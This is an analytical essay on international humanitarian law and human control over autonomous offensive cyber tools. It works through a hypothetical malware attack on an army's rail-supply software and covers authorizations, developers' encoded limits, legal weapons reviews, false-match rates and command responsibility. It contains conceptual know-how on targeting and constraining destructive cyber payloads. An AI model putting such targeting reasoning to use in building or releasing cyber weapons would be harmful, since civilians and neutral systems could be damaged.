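Senior leaders cannot judge every operation themselves. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, or about 22 a day, and expected to exceed that number in 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Many may not have been attacks, since the command also defends networks and supports other forces, but a president still could not study each one closely.

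Delegation does not necessarily weaken control. A colonel who reads the full target file may understand a release better than a president who reads a one-page summary. But the colonel may not know that diplomats are about to agree on a ceasefire. Salmond and colleagues explain that this kind of gap matters more in cyber operations because their effects can cross borders and outlast the mission, so a local decision can have strategic consequences. Keeping all authority at the top would address that problem, but leaders would have to understand all of cyberspace, which is impossible, and forces would conduct few operations that did not serve strategic aims.

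Directive 20 and the 2026 memorandum both require higher-level approval for the most dangerous operations. Boddens Hosang notes the same practice with "tactical" nuclear weapons, which need strategic authorization despite their name. For cyber operations, this practice depends on forecasting the danger well. If nobody foresees that a tool could endanger hospital patients, a more junior official will decide whether to approve it.

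Standing approval covers a class of operations in advance, so the person who gives it may never consider any particular operation. In 2018, Congress gave the president and defense secretary a limited authority of this kind. If they determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace, they may authorize Cyber Command to take proportional action in response. Deeks thinks this could restrict autonomous tools, because someone has to identify the attacker first. A tool that struck back at intruders would exceed the authority unless its developers had limited it to intrusions that showed signs of coming from those four states. Even then, another state could imitate those signs to provoke a response.

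A standing approval is best treated as control over the kind of operation and the adversary. It doesn't cover whether the harm to the freight company is acceptable, because nobody faced that choice when they gave the approval. Someone has to make that judgment later, and nobody will have made it if the commander who orders release assumes that the standing approval already covered it.

### Legislatures, officials and autonomous tools

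Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, worries that autonomous cyber tools will move decisions about force away from legislatures and civilian officials. Legislators may not know that a tool exists or understand its risks, and a cyber exchange may be over before anyone can consult them. Cyber operations are also harder to investigate afterwards, because journalists have no battlefield to visit and an AI system's choices may be difficult to reconstruct. US law requires the military to report certain cyber operations to congressional defense committees within 48 hours, but a conflict could escalate considerably in that time.

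Deeks expects defense ministries to gain influence within government relative to foreign and justice ministries, and computer scientists relative to lawyers. Part of the concern is that legislatures have the most power before a conflict begins, when they can demand evidence that force is justified. Once troops are fighting, voting against the operation can look unpatriotic.

Deeks also raises the opposite possibility, that diplomats and civilian lawyers could have time to influence choices a commander would otherwise make in the field, because developers have to settle in advance how an autonomous tool will behave. The military may not welcome their involvement, and the agencies may fail to agree. But a tool's limits are set before its release, so ministers can ask to see them.

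Some scholars think fears of escalation are overblown. Deeks cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who note that cyber operations have led to little escalation, perhaps because states often lack the means to retaliate when they need them. If they are right, consulting a legislature late may be less dangerous. Deeks replies that autonomous tools could weaken this restraint by finding ways into an enemy's systems faster and by interacting unpredictably with one another. Her reply is plausible but rests mostly on what such tools might do.

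The American record also suggests that autonomy only partly explains why decisions moved toward the military. NSPM-13 moved them because a president wanted faster operations, and would have done so even if every tool had needed constant human direction. Deeks's worry about legislatures mainly concerns how states enter conflicts. In the rail case the war has already begun, so the more practical concern is whether civilian officials ever looked at the tool's limits.

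### What to ask for in an authorization

An assessor should ask for the approval and a record of what the approver knew when signing it. The assessor would learn very little from a general's order to "disrupt army rail supply and avoid civilian freight", because it does not identify the software, and "avoid" could mean that the general accepted no civilian losses or only hoped for few.

A useful approval would name the army's supply network as the target. Nobody can list every machine in advance, so the approval should also describe the target in plain language and include what the staff learned about other users. If the general knew that civilian firms might have the same software, the approval should state how much harm to them was acceptable, and why.

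The authorization should also specify what the tool may do to a machine, how long the effect may last, and which networks or countries the tool must not enter. "Disable" is too vague, since it could mean freezing the software for three days or destroying a component. Governments disagree about which of those is an attack, so a plain description of the effect lets an assessor apply either view.

Approvals need end dates because the facts behind them go out of date. Salmond and colleagues note that operations relying on long-term access to a network can take months or years to prepare. The general might therefore sign before the freight company has bought the software. The approval should state the last day an operator may release the tool and the last day the tool may act. The published text of the 2026 memorandum requires neither date.

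Some changes should require fresh approval even before the end date, such as a new target description, the discovery of civilian users, spread into another country, or a ceasefire. The approval should also name who can halt the operation and how. The 2026 memorandum requires companies to stop when they discover that they have exceeded their limits, but nobody would discover this if the tool sends no reports. Before approving such a tool, the general should ask what it will do if the operator loses contact with it. A duty to seek new approval cannot stop the tool at that point, though an expiry date written into its code still can.

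## Control when the tool is designed and reviewed

An expiry date, like any other limit that holds once nobody can reach the tool, works only if somebody put it there beforehand. This suggests that an assessor should look first at the developers, for the following reasons:

1. Software does what its instructions make it do with the data it meets.
2. Once a cyber tool is running, its operator often cannot change or stop it.
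3. The limits that hold while it runs are therefore mostly the ones people set beforehand.
4. Developers set those limits.
5. Developers therefore exercise most of the human control over the operation.

Tim McFarland, a legal researcher at the University of Queensland, gives the fullest support for starting here, in a chapter of the book that Liivoja and Väljataga edited. He argues that autonomy is a way of controlling software in which people apply the control in advance instead of in real time. He imagines a cyber weapon that carries a description of a certain type of database, searches until it finds a system that matches, and then damages that system. The developers chose the targets when they wrote the description, although the weapon may appear to choose them itself.

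By the same reasoning, the rail developers determined what would happen to the freight company's two machines when they wrote a target description broad enough to match them.

McFarland also discusses the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams entered programs that had to protect their own software and attack their rivals' without human help. Each program had to choose which flaws to repair, which teams to attack and how to allocate limited resources. The developers had to encode the reasoning for these choices beforehand. They controlled their programs by writing a method for choosing targets, which gave them looser control than specifying the targets themselves.

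Liivoja and Väljataga reach a similar conclusion about precautions. They expect attention to shift from the moment of use to people far removed from it, who are better placed to foresee and influence what the tool does. They count states and commanders among these people, as well as developers, so their view supports assessing control early in the operation but doesn't show that developers have most of it.

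### Faults and learned behavior

A broken program also follows its instructions. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist writing in Liivoja and Väljataga's book, observes that almost all nontrivial automated systems contain bugs, which alone makes it impossible to predict their behavior with certainty. The developers who write a bug don't intend its effect. They control a tool's behavior only if it is roughly what they intended, so tracing the behavior back to them doesn't show that they controlled it.

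Outsiders can interfere too. In openDemocracy's *Thoughts on autonomous weapons systems and meaningful human control of cyber*, Hanne Eggen Røislien, a researcher at the Norwegian Cyber Defence Academy, agrees that cyber operations are essentially about programming, but worries that malware already hidden in a military's own systems could alter software the military builds. The tool would still run as programmed, but some of its instructions would come from the enemy.

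Machine learning creates a harder problem because developers don't write a learned model rule by rule. Suppose the rail developers train a model on records from several hundred army computers and several hundred civilian ones. The model might pick up on an accidental difference, such as an old version of the supply software that the army was slow to replace. It would then also match the computers of a freight company that was equally slow to update, even though nobody decided that old software indicates an army computer.

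McFarland argues that the operator must be taken to intend the learning process itself, even if nobody can say exactly which rules it will produce. This is a good account of who is responsible for the tool, but a less convincing account of control, since a person who shuffles a deck intends the shuffle without choosing the hand. McFarland himself describes control as the measures people take to determine how software behaves, and by that definition developers have less control the more they leave to training.

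AI agents weaken the connection further. The agents that did most of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign were built on a general-purpose model, and other people then deployed them. If someone told such an agent in ordinary language to leave civilian freight alone, it would have to identify which machines that covered, and language models sometimes misinterpret or fail to follow instructions. An expiry date enforced by separate code is more reliable because it takes effect whatever the model outputs. An assessor should therefore check whether code enforces each limit or the model has only been instructed to follow it.

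In their chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book, Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, two Australian specialists in weapons law, similarly suggest coding the ban on attacking legally specially protected objects as a "red line", especially in tools that can adapt. This helps only if the tool can recognize the protected object, so it would not protect a hospital whose computers the tool can't distinguish from others.

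### What encoded constraints can do

The developers of the rail tool could confine it to a range of network addresses, set a date after which it stops, cap the number of payloads, or require more features to match before a payload runs. Stuxnet's developers, for instance, made its payload run only if it found a specific industrial configuration.

Unlike a human supervisor, these constraints work at any hour and at any speed, but they depend on what the tool can read. An expiry date may fail on a computer whose clock is wrong. A cap of ten payloads limits the total damage, but some of the ten may hit the freight company's machines if the tool reaches them before the army's. A narrower target description spares more civilian machines but may miss army computers, and after a routine software update it might match nothing. Someone has to decide how many missed targets to accept to spare one civilian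 machine. That decision is partly military and moral, and engineers have no special authority to make it.

Developers also don't necessarily set every limit in place before release. openDemocracy quotes Michael Schmitt as saying that either the designer or an operator must program a fully autonomous system to work within specified parameters. In an example McFarland borrows from the legal scholar William Boothby, engineers design an autonomous aircraft's sensors and software, but mission planners decide where it will search, for how long, and with which weapons.

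The rail tool's developers could likewise leave the expiry date and permitted network blank for the operator to fill in on the day. The operator would then set the limits, using a mechanism the developers had provided. Developers therefore set the limits for only some tools, so an assessor needs the settings used at release as well as the code.

### What developers know and what the law asks of them

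A developer who sets all of a tool's limits may still know too little about the target and the wider war to set them well. Tattersall and Copeland expect governments to build most of these tools themselves, partly because private companies would lack the intelligence to aim them and the combat experience to design realistic legal tests. They also want legal advisers to help design the tools.

Those arrangements narrow the gap, but information goes out of date and some judgments can't be made early. Tattersall and Copeland wrote in 2021 that no algorithm could carry out a full proportionality analysis as people do. Militaries already had software that estimated the damage a bomb would do to its surroundings, but it usually supported a commander's decision. A developer could encode a cap of five civilian machines, but whether five is acceptable depends on the military advantage expected on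 the day of the attack. The developer would therefore be applying someone else's judgment or guessing at it.

The wording of Article 57 is also a reason not to focus on developers, because its duties fall on people who plan or decide upon an attack. Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor and former US military lawyer, points out in Liivoja and Väljataga's book that the duties apply to everyone who does so, and that using an autonomous weapon therefore does not take an attack outside the rules. His argument does not imply that every programmer counts as someone who plans an attack.

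The wording is best read according to what a person did, whatever their job title. A developer who worked out which features distinguish an army computer for this attack did part of a target planner's job. A developer who wrote a general-purpose component used in ten different tools did not plan any attack. Neither developer decided on the attack. Developers may therefore have more influence than the commander over which machines the payload reaches, while the commander still carries most of the legal duties.

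Tattersall and Copeland expect civilians to prepare most autonomous cyber tools, because conventional forces rarely have the skills, and they foresee more partnerships between governments and companies. A general can order a military programmer to rewrite a target description, but the state has to control a company mainly through the contract, which can specify error rates and tests. The supplier may still keep its code secret for security or export reasons, in which case the state has to judge the tool by its results.

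Work on secret projects may also be divided so finely that no single developer controls much. A chapter by Samuli Haataja in the same book cites an account that separate teams may have built parts of Stuxnet without knowing its overall purpose. In such a case, it would make more sense to question whoever assembled the parts, or the official who accepted delivery, than the people who wrote them.

### Whether a developer can be guilty of a war crime

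A developer may have shaped the harm without committing any crime. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) concentrates on soldiers who deploy or rely on autonomous tools, but anyone prosecuting a developer would also have to meet the legal requirements it sets out. For attacks on civilians, the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires knowledge and intent. In its 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, the court described directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". The rail developers arguably selected the target, but somebody else decided on the attack.

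Timing is also a difficulty, because a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict and a developer may finish a tool years before one begins. Jain assumes that a conflict exists, which makes sense for soldiers but does not resolve this difficulty. A prosecutor might argue that the developer assisted a crime that others committed after the conflict began. The Rome Statute covers people who provide the means for a crime, but only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it.

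That condition would probably exclude a developer who wrote a sloppy target description in peacetime for a war that might never come, but it might not exclude one who built a tool to wreck civilian hospitals in a war the government was already planning. The purpose of the work seems to matter more here than its date, though purpose is harder to prove when the conflict is still remote.

Jain shows that courts regularly infer intent from conduct and circumstances, for example that someone who stabbed a person in the stomach meant to kill. If any reasonable commander would have seen that civilians would be attacked, a court may presume that the accused knew and intended this, unless the accused can rebut the presumption. The same reasoning might establish intent for a developer who tested the rail tool, saw it match one civilian company after another, and delivered it as safe, but it would not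 do so for one who merely failed to test enough.

Jain thinks it more appropriate to hold the warring party responsible than to prosecute individuals when harm results from flaws in development, poor training or a mistaken reading of the law. Jain's example is the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which resulted from a misidentified building and a targeting process that failed to catch the error. The committee that reviewed the bombing did not think the aircrew or senior leaders should be held criminally responsible.

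This is persuasive for honest mistakes in a large project. It is less satisfactory for the developer imagined earlier, who knew that civilian firms bought the software and told no one. The state may have to answer for the damage, but the fault was one person's. (A commander's own liability for subordinates is a separate matter, and depends largely on what the commander knew or should have known.)

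### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". By 2021 the Protocol had 174 parties. The Protocol does not define "weapon" or prescribe a review method, so each state decides what to review and how. Tattersall and Copeland recommend nine steps for the review, which the table applies to the rail tool.

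| Step | What the reviewer does | In the rail case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and performance | Describe how the tool works and how reliably | Examine the spread, target description, payload and encoded constraints |
| 2. Normal or expected use | State what the tool is for and how forces will use it | Disabling one army's rail supply software |
| 3. Need for review | Decide whether it is a new weapon, means or method of warfare | Depends on the state's definitions and on what the payload does |
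| 4. Specific law | Look for a treaty or customary rule about this type of weapon | No specific ban, though some states might see a likeness to booby-traps |
| 5. General law | Test the tool against the rules on suffering, indiscriminate weapons, proportionality and the environment | Check whether it can tell army computers from civilian ones |
| 6. Other international law | Consider matters such as neutrality and human rights | Consider its passage through neutral countries and the copies it leaves behind |
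| 7. Public interest and conscience | Consider likely changes in the law, and principles of humanity where no treaty applies | Ask whether a future ban would make the tool useless |
| 8. Domestic law | Check for national limits on owning or using it | Check whether the armed forces may hold such a tool |
| 9. Conclusion | Clear the tool, clear it with conditions, or refuse | Perhaps clear it for one network until a fixed date |

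The rail tool might never get past the third step. Tattersall and Copeland found that only a few of the states that conduct these reviews had publicly said that the reviews cover cyber capabilities. Among states outside the Protocol, only the United States had said so. Some lawyers also argue that software is a method of warfare, not a weapon or a means of warfare, because the harm comes from the targeted machine carrying out commands. States party to the Protocol must review methods too, but they usually review general procedures rather than individual tools.

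Limiting the review to "normal or expected use" keeps it manageable, since almost any weapon can be misused and a reviewer can't be expected to imagine every way. But it also lets whoever describes the use strongly influence the result. If the tool is described as "for use against the enemy army's supply network", the reviewer may never ask about freight companies. A better description would include how the tool reaches that network and what else it will pass through on the way.

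Tattersall and Copeland would let a reviewer approve a tool without knowing exactly how it will cause its effect, if the effect is predictable and the law does not ban the mechanism. This is sensible for learned models, whose workings even their developers may be unable to explain. It also makes the review depend heavily on testing.

### When reviewing the tool means judging the attack

Someone reviewing a rifle asks whether soldiers can aim it and what its bullets do to people. The reviewer presumes that soldiers will choose lawful targets, and leaves the legality of each shot to be judged under the law of targeting. Tattersall and Copeland argue that this presumption fails once a weapon carries out targeting decisions itself. The reviewer must then examine both the weapon and how it will be used, including any rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions that its code has to apply.

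For a tool built for one target, the two examinations nearly become one. Liivoja and Väljataga doubt that lawyers can strictly separate weapons law, which judges a weapon by its normal use, from targeting law, which judges its use in specific circumstances. The rail tool shows why, because its normal use is a single attack. To judge whether the tool can distinguish army computers from civilian ones, the reviewer has to find out who else runs the software, and the commander has to answer the same question before ordering the release.

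This overlap is useful because a reviewer who discovers the freight company three months before release can send the tool back for a narrower description, while an operator who discovers it an hour before release can probably only call off the attack. The overlap is also dangerous because the commander may treat the reviewer's approval as a judgment that the attack is lawful.

Jensen, in the same book, concludes that the duty to take precautions is not an insurmountable obstacle to autonomous weapons as long as states review them rigorously and keep reviewing them as they learn. That may be right about whether a state can lawfully have such a weapon. But when a commander decides on a particular release, even an excellent review provides evidence that is only as recent as the review.

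### One payload in six

Suppose testing shows that the rail tool's target description matches all 10 army machines and wrongly matches only 0.04% of the others. The tool reaches 5,000 machines, so it wrongly matches about 2 of the 4,990 others. The payload therefore runs on 12 machines, and 2 of them, or one in six, are civilian, even though the tool classifies 99.96% of all machines correctly.

The reason is that army machines are so rare among the machines it checks. Even a tiny error rate produces a noticeable number of false matches when the tool applies it to thousands of computers, and there are only ten correct matches to set against them. The proportion therefore changes with the tool's spread, even if nobody touches the target description:

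| Machines reached, including all 10 army machines | Expected false matches | Share of payloads that hit civilian systems |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | About 2% |
| 5,000 | 2 | About 17% |
| 50,000 | 20 | About 67% |

A limit on where the tool may spread can thus protect civilians as much as a better target description can. Developers also cannot work out the one-in-six figure from the code alone. They may know the false-match rate, but they need intelligence about the network to estimate how many machines the tool will reach and how many of those belong to the army.

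Tattersall and Copeland offer "98–99% certainty that an object is a military objective" as an example of a performance standard. When the rail tool finds a match, the chance that the machine belongs to the army is only 10 in 12, or about 83%, even though the tool is right about 99.96% of all machines. To raise that chance to 98% over the same 5,000 machines, the false-match rate would have to fall to about 0.004%, or roughly one machine in 24,000. A contract or review that sets a percentage should specify which of these quantities the percentage refers to.

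Such low error rates are also hard to demonstrate. If the true rate is 0.04%, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen civilian machines has about a two-thirds chance of finding no false matches. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.04%, testers would need to find no false matches on about 7,500 machines, which is more than the tool reaches. Tattersall and Copeland stress that reliability figures mean little without a stated level of statistical confidence. They add that a single-use tool is unlikely to send back data on its performance, so the evidence has to come from testing and training.

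The calculation treats false matches as random, but in practice they probably are not. The freight company matches because it runs the same software as the army, and every computer on which the company installed that software may match. A test on thousands of machines without the software would find no errors and prove very little. The reviewer would learn more by asking the vendor's other customers, or by discreetly finding out who they are, than by running another thousand tests.

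None of this makes the attack unlawful. IHL sets no maximum percentage of civilian hits, and Tattersall and Copeland describe its standard as reasonableness, although they expect states to demand more than the legal minimum for now. Damaging two freight computers may well be acceptable if the attack also damages ten army ones. But a commander who is told only that the tool is 99.96% accurate cannot weigh the civilian damage against the military gain.

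The numbers also matter for criminal liability. If false matches were independent of one another, the chance of at least one would be about 86%. An ICC trial chamber has required "virtual certainty" that a consequence will follow, though Jain acknowledges that drawing a line between 100% and 95% is uncomfortable. A developer who had calculated the 86% chance would still be some way short of virtual certainty. The developer also would not have been aiming at civilians, so the harm would usually raise questions of proportionality and precautions.

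### Review after a change

States generally accept that a substantially modified weapon counts as new under Article 36. Deciding what is substantial is harder with software, where changing a few characters may matter more than replacing a thousand lines. Tattersall and Copeland suggest that updating a tool's means of entry may not require a new review if the target network and effect stay the same, but that changing its payload, intended target or method of spread would.

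Any change to the rail tool's target description ought to require a new review, because it changes who may be harmed. An engineer might take a minute to remove one required feature, and the tool could then target fifty more companies. Reused code needs the same care. Parts of Stuxnet reappeared in later tools, and reviewers of the original could have predicted little about what those parts would do when combined with a different payload. A modification can also improve a tool's compliance with the law, so a new review shouldn't be so slow that developers avoid fixing known faults.

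A tool that keeps learning may change without anyone modifying it. Tattersall and Copeland therefore expect review to become ongoing. They propose testing in stages, first on the code and training data, then on a simulated copy of the target, a simulated network, a physical model and, where appropriate, a live environment. A tool that fails would go back for correction. At the end, the reviewer would state whether the tool needs another review, what would trigger it and who would carry it out.

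Reviewing changes the tool learns works while it is in a laboratory or still reports to its operator. Inside the enemy's closed network, the rail tool could learn a new way of recognizing army computers and apply it for weeks before anyone could detect and review the change. The developers would have to switch learning off before release or encode a limit on how far the target description may drift. If they cannot say how far it might drift, the reviewer has good reason to refuse clearance.

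## Control when the tool is released

A tool that has passed its legal review has no effect until someone releases it. In the rail case, the general and the developers may have finished their work months before a commander gives the order. Release is therefore often the last decision made by someone who can know both the tool and the situation, which is the main reason to assess control at that point.

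This reason is stronger if nobody can reach the tool after its release. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may operate without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. People have to make any judgments about such a system before it starts.

International humanitarian law also gives release special weight. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "refrain from deciding to launch" it if they expect excessive civilian harm. Some governments disliked the phrase "those who plan or decide" when they negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s. According to *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020), the Swiss delegation objected that it could burden junior soldiers with their superiors' duties. Most delegations still preferred a single rule that would also cover close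 combat, where a junior officer may have to decide.

The operator may not plan the attack or decide on it, but CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* extends the duties to those who carry out attacks. The Tallinn Manual's commentary describes operators who deliver a cyber weapon to a chosen part of a network without knowing what the target is. They need to make only the checks feasible for them, but they must act if they learn that the target is protected. If the rail operator also does not know what the target is, an assessor will learn more from the commander's order than from the operator's release of the tool.

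### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 opens by requiring "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. This duty also covers operations that are not attacks, so it applies to the rail tool's spread even if only the payload counts as an attack. The Tallinn experts, whom Jensen quotes, read "constant" literally and asked for "situational awareness at all times, not merely during the preparatory stage". The commander's duty therefore continues after release. Even if the tool sends no reports, the staff can watch for outages at civilian firms and for news from the software's vendor. They might discover the freight company that way, though perhaps too late to spare it.

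The next duty is to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. The commander cannot check twelve machines that the tool has not yet found, but can check the assumption that only army computers match the target description. Peter Margulies, a law professor who contributed to Liivoja and Väljataga's book, argues that states must gather intelligence on an adversary's network beforehand wherever feasible, by espionage if necessary. He writes that an autonomous tool without a map of the network is "flying blind", but acknowledges that his proposal goes beyond settled law.

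How long the duty to verify lasts depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". Margulies takes it to mean practicable, considering resources, technology and the tactical disadvantage of revealing a method to the enemy. Jean-François Queguiner still regards the rules on precautions as clear standards of conduct, with flexible wording that allows for inevitable mistakes. If a tool sends nothing back, verification more or less ends at release because little else is feasible. If the tool can report what it finds, more checks become feasible and the duty arguably continues.

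The commander must also choose means and methods that avoid or minimize incidental civilian harm. Release is a good point to assess this duty because the commander can still choose among alternatives. Instead of letting the tool spread, an operator might be able to place it by hand on ten army computers that analysts have already identified. If this would work about as well without much added risk, the commander should choose it because it would spare the freight company. The commander could also shorten the tool's running time or limit it to a smaller network. Once the tool is running, the commander can no longer make these changes unless it accepts new settings.

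As a further precaution, Margulies recommends that tools using machine learning compare the results of several differently trained models, so that one model's mistake doesn't determine the target. Margulies likens relying on one model to the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software relied on a single sensor. That sensor exaggerated the risk of a stall, leading to two fatal crashes. The developers would have to build in this check, but the commander could refuse to release a tool without it.

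Proportionality is the duty that a commander can most fully meet when releasing the tool. Because the rule concerns expected harm, later surprises do not make an honest and careful estimate unlawful. But the estimate must cover the tool's whole running time, so considering only the first day of a month-long attack is not enough.

Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. It does not specify who must do this, so the duty seems to fall on anyone able to stop the attack. Jensen accepts that some attacks, such as firing a missile or a field cannon, cannot be stopped once they have begun, and thinks the attacker's duty to keep checking lasts until launch. But Jensen also says that all autonomous cyber systems must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on outside information or on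 evidence they gather themselves.

These two statements are hard to reconcile if nobody can recall the rail tool. The comparison with a cannon, whose shell lands within a minute, is much less persuasive when weeks pass between release and effect, especially if dormant malware is already an attack, as most of the Tallinn experts thought. Jensen's stricter statement therefore seems better for slow tools. Developers could meet it with code that blocks the payload when the tool finds signs of a civilian owner, such as a freight company's name on the software license. The commander would need to know before release that this check existed and how often it failed.

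If the payload has already run, Margulies would require the attacking state to help repair collateral damage where feasible, for example by providing a patch through a neutral organization. A patch might get the freight company working again within a day, but it would not show that anyone had been able to stop the attack.

### Whether a person has to make the judgment

Jensen's central claim is that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not say a human must perform it. On this reading, the law would allow software to verify targets and weigh civilian harm if it could do so as well as people do. Jensen wants to hold autonomous weapons to the "best application possible" of the law instead of the "best application humanly possible". Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be an end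 in itself.

The ICRC reads the same rules differently. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it says the rules require "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that the design and use of AI systems must enable combatants to make them. In 2018 it had argued on ethical grounds for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and what the weapon eventually does in a specific attack. Greece and Germany agree that the law requires some degree of human control over target selection.

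Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, gives a practical reason to doubt that software can apply these rules. Terms such as "excessive" are vague, perhaps deliberately, so that commanders can use their judgment and others can later challenge it. A computer system needs precisely labeled examples to learn from, and these may not exist for such terms.

Jensen is right that Article 57 does not expressly require a person to recognize each target. But the drafters clearly had people in mind when they wrote "those who plan or decide", and Jensen agrees that the duties bind commanders who order autonomous weapons into battle. Both sides therefore accept that people are responsible for the release. They disagree about how much of the later analysis people may leave to software.

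This disagreement hardly matters for the rail tool. The tool only compares technical features and cannot weigh harm to two freight computers against the value of slowing an army, so on either view people must complete the analysis that Jensen describes before they release the tool. The disagreement would matter more for an AI agent that could investigate who owned a machine and estimate the damage. Jensen would ask how well the agent did this, while the ICRC would still ask whether a person had been able to judge that particular attack.

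Diplomats seem to be moving toward allowing early judgment. The UN experts' recent wording calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports growing agreement that people may exercise such judgment before deployment. These talks concern lethal weapons, so they would not settle the rail case, but they make it harder to argue that only a decision about each individual target can count as human control.

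### Limits as an extension of the user's will

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends control at release on philosophical grounds. Wood argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon they cannot supervise or recall if they set its limits beforehand and understand it well enough to predict what it will do. The weapon then extends its user's will, as a thermostat does when it keeps an office at the temperature someone chose that morning.

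One of Wood's examples is an anti-tank weapon whose sensors can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can send it out at night, when enemy tanks are in the field but civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood thinks the commander still had control, because the commander understood and accepted the risk. Wood compares this commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians may also be inside.

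Wood attaches conditions to this argument. Responsible use requires narrow limits on where and for how long the weapon operates, and the weapon must not learn in the field. Precautions should also increase with the time and distance between release and impact.

The anti-tank example is convincing largely because of geography. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot strike a city fifty miles away, and a commander can send someone to look for bulldozers in the area. The rail developers can confine their tool to a range of network addresses, but they can't tell from the addresses who is using the computers. If the tool can also move into networks that no analyst has examined, as the NotPetya malware did when it spread around the world in 2017, the commander can foresee little about its effects. Such a release fails Wood's own conditions. Wood's argument would hold up reasonably well if analysts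 had mapped the network and the tool could neither leave it nor run for more than a few days.

Wood is less clear about what follows when a user fails the conditions. In one passage, Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the weapon but exercises it negligently. In another, Wood says that deploying a system does not amount to meaningful control unless the user is competent. A commander who released the rail tool into unknown networks therefore had control of it by the first standard but not by the second.

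The first standard is useful for assigning blame, because nobody should escape responsibility by being careless. But almost anyone who released anything would pass it as a test of control, so the second standard is better for assessing control at release. It requires evidence of what the commander could foresee.

Wood also describes how human judgment can disappear before a weapon is released. Commanders increasingly use decision support systems, which analyze intelligence and recommend targets. Commanders who defer to the recommendations are doing what Wood calls "offloading" their will, even if a person formally approves every strike. If an AI system recommended releasing the rail tool and the commander agreed without examining the reasons, a human would be present at release but would contribute very little to the decision.

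Under international humanitarian law, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance generally requires their conduct to cause the harm in "one causal step". Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that a civilian who deploys a system of autonomous AI agents does not meet this test, because the system produces the harm through its own later decisions, after the civilian has disengaged. The guidance would then treat the deployment as indirect participation, which they think conflicts with the guidance's purpose. Wood's reasoning suggests that the deployment is direct participation, at least if the civilian could foresee what the agents would do.

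### When the subordinate is software

If the rail tool did something that would be a war crime, prosecutors might be unable to show that the commander intended it or knew it would happen. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025) uses the term "accountability gap" for the difficulty of holding people criminally responsible when they have little or no control over an autonomous weapon's targeting. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020), Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose filling the gap with command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or repress their subordinates' crimes.

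Buchan and Tsagourias take the unusual step of treating the software itself as the subordinate. They argue that autonomous cyber weapons operate within a system like that of soldiers, who make their own decisions subject to orders, training and supervision. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecution would have to show that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise control properly.

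Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish crimes, so rank alone is not enough. An ICC trial chamber, in its 2016 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba (later acquitted on appeal), considered whether a commander could issue orders, ensure that forces obeyed them, and withdraw those forces from the fighting. For software, Buchan and Tsagourias look at whether the commander can restrict its targets, networks and running time, monitor what it does, change its instructions, and switch it off. A commander cannot punish a program, but can "repress" its crimes by having someone correct the fault or by withdrawing the tool.

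The "should have known" requirement also covers commanders who failed to ask. Buchan and Tsagourias would not accept a lack of technical expertise as an excuse. If a security company had published a report on the tool's defects, the commander would be expected to know about them. They concede that it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to predict how a highly autonomous tool will behave inside a private network, but add that a reasonable commander would not release a tool into a place where it was uncontrollable, unpredictable or untested. The inquiry therefore returns to the decision to release the tool.

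The timing of control is a serious problem for Buchan and Tsagourias's proposal. An ICC chamber has held that the commander must have effective control at least when the crimes are about to happen. Suppose the rail tool enters a closed network, where the commander can no longer stop or correct it, and runs its payload on day 20. Buchan and Tsagourias maintain that the duty to control continues after release, but that duty doesn't give the commander the means to carry it out. They accept that effective control is questionable in such cases, although limits in the code may count in favor of finding it. A commander who gave up every means of intervening might therefore escape liability under this doctrine.

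Alessandra Spadaro's *A Weapon is No Subordinate* rejects the comparison with soldiers altogether, arguing that the doctrine depends on a relationship between individuals and that control over a weapon is a different kind of control. This objection seems right, because a soldier can understand an order, refuse an unlawful one and fear punishment, and the rail tool can do none of these things. Buchan and Tsagourias also have to explain how a program can commit a crime. Their preferred answer is that a wrongful act is enough for this purpose, even without a guilty mind, but this moves the doctrine still further from its usual use.

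Their practical advice does not depend on the comparison. They expect commanders to confirm that a tool has passed its tests, works only within limits of place and time, and can recognize protected targets. They also consider an officer who takes over a command and learns that a predecessor left a tool waiting in an enemy network. If the tool's attack would be a crime, the new commander should try to prevent it. In a closed network, warning the enemy may be the only way to do that, and it would reveal the operation. Many commanders would resist this, which is another reason to make sure before release that the tool has some way to stop.

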